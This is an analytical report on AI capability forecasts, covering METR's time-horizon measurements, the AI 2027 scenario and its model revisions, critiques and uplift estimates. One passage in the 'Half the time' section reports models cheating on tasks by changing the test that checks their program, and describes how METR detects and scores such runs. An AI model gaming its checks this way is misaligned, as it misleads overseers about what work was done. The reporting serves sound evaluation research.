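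Naam thinks the gap is even larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he used figures from AI companies to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in the companies' own research. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimated about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

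Differences in context could explain much of Naam's gap, though even an eighteenfold difference would not cover all of it. The slow growth is harder to explain away, but growth looks faster at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, but the results suggest that OpenAI's agents were getting better at long tasks much faster than they were becoming dependable on short ones.

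METR's newest suite tests messy work more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. The full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

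Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models may get better at coding for years without improving as much at choosing what to research. That skill is a large part of what separates an Automated Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

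### Half the time

METR chose the 50% horizon partly because it is the easiest point to measure, though it can sound like a low standard. Estimating a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If the simple curve with β = 1 held that far, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those. Retrying won't help much with the tasks it always fails.

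Forecasters who care about reliability can use the 80% horizon, which doubles at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon. The stricter standard therefore delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, the delay is about seven months when horizons double every 89 days, or fifteen months when they double every 196 days.

Cheating makes even the 50% time horizon uncertain. For example, a model might change the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program. METR searches for such runs with keywords and language models, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding how to score them. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks of a certain length honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. Its odds of success are 2 to 3 if METR counts cheating as failure and 3 to 2 if METR counts it as success. If β = 1 and the odds change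 by the same factor at every length, counting cheating as success makes the horizon 2.25 times longer.

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may hide that it could have done the task without cheating. Failure seems the more relevant score for forecasting when AI will replace programmers, since an employer wants the work done. Metavert also mentions cases from January 2026 in which agents followed the instructions but lost credit for aiming at a stated score threshold.

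### A horizon and a job

METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could do every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks cover a narrow range of work, it compares AI with a person new to the job, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

It is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, or whether every job needs a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Answering unrelated customer questions for a year is similarly thousands of short tasks, and automating that job might require a modest horizon with very high reliability. But an engineer who maintains one system for a year keeps using what they learned in earlier months. Splitting that year into short tasks would lose much of this knowledge, so success at short tasks is weaker evidence that AI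 could do the engineer's job.

Kokotajlo's candidate thresholds for an Automated Coder, which ran from one month to 100 years, reflect this difficulty.

### Two curves through the same points

The higher the threshold, the more the date depends on the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, then n doublings take:

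d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds d ÷ (1 − r), however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date.

Exponential growth in the time horizon is hard to distinguish from faster growth with only a handful of uncertain measurements. Suppose the horizon has doubled six times in two years. Each doubling could have taken four months, or each could have taken 10% less time than the last, falling from 5.1 months to 3.0. These two curves start and finish at the same points, and between them they never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider than that, running from about half the estimate to more than twice it.

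After the last measurement the curves separate quickly. Starting again from 16 hours in March 2026:

| 50% horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | November 2026 |
| 100 working years | Autumn 2030 | December 2027 |
| Infinite | Never | June 2028 |

The two curves reach a one-month horizon six months apart and a 100-year horizon nearly three years apart. These dates only illustrate the effect, because the 10% is an assumption.

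In METR's published comparison, an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. That counts against a strong acceleration over those six years, but a mild one would be much harder to detect. The later data are less clear. The doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the fit starts later. An accelerating curve would produce this pattern, but a single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth would produce much the same one.

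Arguments besides the fit support acceleration. People can work on a project for years because they notice mistakes and change their plans. An AI that learned to do this equally well might have no limit on the length of its tasks, whereas a time horizon that grew exponentially would always be finite. AI could also speed up AI research. METR's November study of Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that the company's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

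By contrast, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same gain in capability, so calling progress "exponential" describes the chosen measure as much as the AI. In Fithian's flat stretch, for example, a model improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it entered and slow down as it left. Forecasters can still extrapolate the horizon itself, but a bend in the line could come from the tasks rather than the AI. The AI Futures authors nevertheless put substantial weight on faster-than-exponential growth, both in AI 2027 and in their later forecasting models.

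## AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo made his name as a forecaster with *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The post is an imagined history of the next five years of AI. He wrote the events of 2022, assumed they had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it.

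Kokotajlo described chatbots that people would pay for but intellectuals would find shallow, followed in 2023 by enormous hype and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States and China would fight over chips, including through export controls. By 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before answering, and in 2026 AI assistants would finally do useful paid work.

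In 2025, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not 2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Alexander was by then writing a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he was not a neutral judge, but readers can check the post themselves. Kokotajlo's record is good on what AI products would look like, but it is little evidence about when AI will automate research, because the published history stopped at 2026. He had planned to use readers' comments to write 2027 and continue until the singularity.

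### The scenario

The continuation, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They again worked forwards, writing up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the result to make it enjoyable to read.

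The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its assistants fail at simple errands, while its coding agents begin to change how programmers work. By the end of that year OpenBrain is building data centres for a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. Coding automation becomes established in early 2026. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

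From there the company uses AI to speed up AI research. Better AI coders help produce AI researchers, which design better successors, and the company has superintelligence before the end of 2027. The authors first wrote an ending in which the race continues and AI kills everyone. Then, from roughly the same premises, they wrote a more hopeful ending in which people slow down.

*AI 2027* is built around the year its authors considered most likely, but their median estimates for the arrival of a superhuman coder were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The AI Futures Project complained that *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* later implied it had been confident about 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the scenario explaining that their medians had been later than that.

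Some newspapers attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo that winter. The mistake was understandable, because the group's website showed Lifland's settings by default, although it labelled them as his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

### The model behind the date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. The simpler one extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic counted an AI as a superhuman coder once its horizon reached 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland set the threshold at ten years. They assigned a probability of somewhat over 40% to exponential growth, about the same to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the rest to growth that slows down.

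With 167 working hours in a month, Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings away and Lifland's about 16. The waits are:

| Curve | To 1.5 months of work | To ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

On the exponential curve, Lifland's stricter standard costs more than two years. On the accelerating curve, it costs eight months.

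The forecasters then shortened these waits because they expected AI to speed up research. They assumed that AI was already making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast, and Lifland expected that to rise to 8.5 times by the time a superhuman coder arrived. They assumed AI would not speed up the growth of computing power and averaged the two rates, so overall progress would by then be (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast. Even the "exponential" curve therefore grew faster than exponentially over calendar time.

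Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps", because success on a tidy benchmark does not make an AI a good engineer. They first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They then estimated how much longer time horizons would have to grow before AI could reliably complete projects that take about a month and have clear instructions and automatic tests. Finally, they added time for AI to handle what such projects leave out, including larger and more complicated programs, and to become fast and cheap. Their central guesses for these last steps totaled about two years, before accounting for any speed-up.

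With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 and the benchmark method December 2028. He chose 2030 for his own forecast because he thought the models might be flawed or incomplete.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The most serious objection was that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months after the start, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would arrive before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested something similar by replacing the 15 minutes in the code with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many of the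 simulations used other curves.

The 10% figure therefore mattered a great deal, but Lifland and Jurkovic had given it no uncertainty. At 7% the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months, and at 15% after 30. Titotal thought their reasons for choosing 10% were weak. They had argued, for example, that going from one-week to one-year projects takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. Titotal suspected the opposite, since an amateur can complete a week-long project by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs experience.

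The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that research in 2022 was only 0.6 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. Once titotal included the assumed research speed-up, the central accelerating curve did not match METR's past measurements either.

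The write-up of the benchmark method showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead. The fit also relied on a guess that scores would level off well above the best human result. When titotal estimated that ceiling from the data, the curve suggested that AI had almost reached it already.

Titotal drew six curves to show how little the data constrained the answer, but did not offer a rival date. Each curve was defensible if one accepted some argument for ignoring certain data points. The curves reached Lifland's ten-year threshold anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. People were making life decisions based on *AI 2027*, and titotal thought they should prefer plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

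### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at once and at length in December 2025. The backwards run had exposed a bug, they acknowledged in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland had intended the extra speed from AI, the part above 1, to grow by equal multiples. The code applied the multiples to the whole speed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give:

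as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The simulation therefore greatly overstated how much AI was helping in the middle of the run, and correcting this alone delayed the median by nine months. With other fixes, several prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the time-horizon method's forecast moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

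The group also apologised for a chart Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared, which showed a curve on which each doubling got 15% easier. They had presented new METR results as consistent with the curve, but the forecasting model had not produced it. The group later found a bug in the chart's code. It pointed out that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against the correct line.

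The authors defended the accelerating curve and now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also expected long projects to depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which would carry over from one long project to the next. They answered the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also allow more time for the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

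That is a fair answer to the example, but the forecast still depends on how quickly doublings get easier, which nobody has measured. Lifland tried to estimate this rate without looking at how it would affect the forecast date. His intuitions about coding projects implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He settled on 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past progress badly.

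Other readers were less troubled by the poor fit. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but judged that its demand for close agreement with past data went too far in several places. Lifland defended publishing a forecast on the grounds that people cannot avoid acting on one. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume either that the career will last or that it might not, even if they refuse to name a probability. This seems right to me, but it justifies making an estimate rather than trusting this one. The correction of more than two years is a good measure of how fragile the original estimate was.

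### The slowdown in METR's trial

In July 2025, while the authors were correcting their assumptions about how much AI helps with research, METR published a randomised trial measuring how AI affects programming speed. The trial covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

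That is an uplift of about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), where 1 would mean no effect. The tools dated from early 2025, and the developers knew their own code so well that an assistant could add little. The result is strong evidence that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, even whether it helps or slows them, but it does not describe the average programmer.

Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that month, citing the corrections to the model and "downlift", presumably a reference to this trial. The group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

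### The AI Futures Model

The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 replaced the separate steps of the old one with a single loop. It tracks effective compute and treats AI's abilities as a function of it. The loop has four parts:

- Effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do and how well it does them.
- Human and AI coding labour, together with the computers available for experiments, determine how many experiments a company can run.
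- Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
- What it learns improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute.

A company with ten times the coding labour doesn't make progress ten times as fast, because its experiments still need computers. Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Once AI has automated coding, the pace of progress depends largely on how fast the AI's research taste improves. In the model, a company with better taste gets more out of the same computers. Lifland first assumed that the best human researchers' taste was 3.7 times as effective as that of the median researcher at a leading company, and later raised the figure to 4. If AI taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, progress keeps accelerating; otherwise, the acceleration fades.

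The model's dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than its predecessor's. The AI Futures Project attributed this mainly to smaller speed-ups in research before coding is fully automated, which the old bug had inflated. Less optimistic assumptions about time horizons also contributed. The group had raised its estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to about 5.5, and it now assumed that each doubling would be 8% easier than the one before, instead of 10%. If effective compute grew steadily, those two changes would increase the time until the horizon became infinite from 45 months to 69.

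With Lifland's settings, the median moved from August 2027 to late 2030. Correcting mistakes in the old model was enough to move it to November 2029, so much of the shift came from those corrections rather than from a changed view of AI.

### Later, then earlier again

The forecasts moved to later dates throughout 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. In the table, AGI means TED-AI, the project's top-expert standard. An Automated Coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, so their rows are not directly comparable.

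| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecaster | Median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 | First model, plus an allowance for its mistakes |
| July 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2033, from 2031 | Corrections to the model; "downlift" |
| August 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | End of 2029, from 2028 | Discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
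| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2035 | Early results of the new model |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | New model |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | New model, moved later for unknown mistakes and scarce data |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; lower threshold |
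| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Three methods in agreement; pace of events against the scenario |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | January 2030 | New methods; smaller allowance for mistakes |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Halstead | January 2029 | First published forecast |

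The April revision came mostly from METR's data. Its new suite gave a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 15 fewer months. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly another six months if the doubling time stays at four months.

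Evidence other than benchmarks supported the same conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were also repeating their predictions of early automation, both privately and publicly. The group gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers expected automation to take longer.

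By August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about two years earlier than at the start of the year. A revision that large in eight months suggests that the medians are accurate to within a couple of years at best. The forecasters' own ranges are wider. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agree that an Automated Coder could come very soon, but they disagree about whether it could take decades. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030, while Lifland gives 10% by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070.

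The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians has stayed at a little over two years, even as both dates have drawn nearer. Lifland's expected wait was about 1.6 times Kokotajlo's at the start of 2026 and 2.7 times by August. When a reader pointed out a similar pattern in their AGI forecasts, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. One might expect their forecasts to converge as the event approaches, since they share a model, an office and most of their evidence.

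The August post also clarified that the forecasts from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, and some authors' assumptions had differed from what the documentation implied. Anyone who expects regulation or a deliberate pause would therefore expect later dates than those in the August post.

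### Uplift and revenue

In August the authors added two ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder without using time horizons. Their preferred method uses coding uplift at the leading companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

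| Date | Uplift − 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 |

The calculation is log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, which take about 21 months. The complete AI Futures Model gives Kokotajlo a date about five months earlier because it has (uplift − 1) doubling faster as AI takes over more of the coding.

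The threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, delays the date by only three or four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. A METR study published that February found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers fixed, the dates are:

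| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. His figure of 2 is a compromise between sources he trusts to different degrees, including a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplied the output of AI research labour as a whole by 1.7.

The doubling time has a similar weakness. Anthropic's surveys had uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months:

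log₂(3 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 3.6 doublings, or one every two months

Claude Mythos Preview arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend in capabilities, and after correcting for this the authors estimated that (uplift − 1) doubles about every 3.5 months. They argue that even if employees exaggerate their uplift, the doubling time is roughly right as long as the exaggeration isn't growing. That holds if people always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial reported that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and multiplying by a constant positive factor can't turn a loss into a gain. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months leans towards the longer estimates of Lifland and Greenblatt.

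The revenue method estimates how much the leading AI company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. So far, annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect growth to slow and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. At a steady sixfold a year, revenue would take about two years and seven months to grow a hundredfold, compared with two years at tenfold. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research.

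All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. This made him slightly more confident, and he moved his forecast one month earlier because events also seemed to be running at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. But the same person chose the inputs to all three methods, and each method feeds into the same model of effective compute. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation. They admit they might have steered towards their existing views without noticing.

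Lifland still moved the combined result later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than before, because the new model had been tested much more. Brendan Halstead, the third author, similarly lowered his modeled probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. One of his worries was that AI might become excellent at programming while remaining poor at judging what is true or doing what its users intend. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could fall behind schedule well before it reaches 20.

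## The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the return to 2027

The August forecasts depended heavily on how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which the forecasters could estimate only from staff surveys, small studies and private guesses. On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of this speedup based on one company's internal records. Five days later the AI Futures authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

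### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work at the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR interviewed about fifteen staff. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, and figures for the company's code output and its spending on running AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

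The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

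| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× |
| Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR found that most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent speed-up comes from a baseline that was too low.

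Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. The majority would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure what it implied for broader work.

### How much of the gain came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

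According to Brinsa, one researcher said in an interview that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, but that staff now tested many more ideas with AI's help. People still directed the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

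In informal Slack polls, staff also thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The results may be consistent with the company progressing only twice as fast, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computers, and many ideas fail.

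Earlier work by METR had given reasons to distrust such figures. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median gain of 3 times in their working speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report that month and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

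Thomas Kwa of METR made a less subjective argument, based on how much code Anthropic's staff merged. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, even though coding is only part of their job. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

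### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on redacted evidence.

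Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

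METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Anthropic also removed the details, so an outsider cannot tell whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

What Anthropic published already differed from what it knew. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

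Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, read the main assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

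### From 1.9 to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first separated AI's contribution from everything else. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and METR attributed about 80% of the gain to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Greenblatt's private estimate in August was also 1.7, but it was for the output of research labour. The new figure is for the pace of progress as a whole, which is much harder to raise. Under the averaging rule in the *AI 2027* model, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast:

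(2.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.7

The increase in labour would have to be larger again, because extra researchers still have to share the computers.

The authors' comparison put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had thought events were moving at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. The authors then tried several ways to estimate a date for an SAR from the new evidence.

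| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

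The first method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further speed-up from automation. It gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The date therefore requires the past year's faster progress to continue, but not an intelligence explosion before the SAR arrives.

The labour method extrapolates the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth. The authors suspect that this assumption is too cautious and that the reports are too optimistic, errors that would shift the date in opposite directions. For the third method, they used a graph of the share of research at Anthropic that AI could do with varying amounts of human help. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same kind of data and got a similar result. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's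 research by mid-2027 and might have nearly automated it by the end of the year.

The fourth method relies on a pattern in which each extra point on Epoch's index now seems to increase uplift more than earlier points did. If the staff reports of uplift are accurate, extending this pattern gives December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, all of the speed-up has happened since then and the date is July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can sustain an intelligence explosion by improving software alone.

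The authors ran their own model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those runs, an SAR arrived by February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because a typical run that reaches 1.7 in November is accelerating even more steeply than that.

All the authors concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, the project's top-expert standard, would arrive before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow development, though they also called for an urgent pause. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

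The close agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use Anthropic's data in some form, and several use METR's estimate or the same staff reports. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a temporary burst, most of the methods will be wrong at once.

### A result the model had almost ruled out

In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The authors considered both wrong inputs and missing mechanisms as explanations. The first possible explanation they listed concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder standard but still below it. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

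In the median filtered run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026. If that is true, AI was much closer to replacing researchers than the forecasters had thought in August. But the filter selects runs that produce a 1.7-fold speed-up, so they are not independent evidence that AI's taste is this good.

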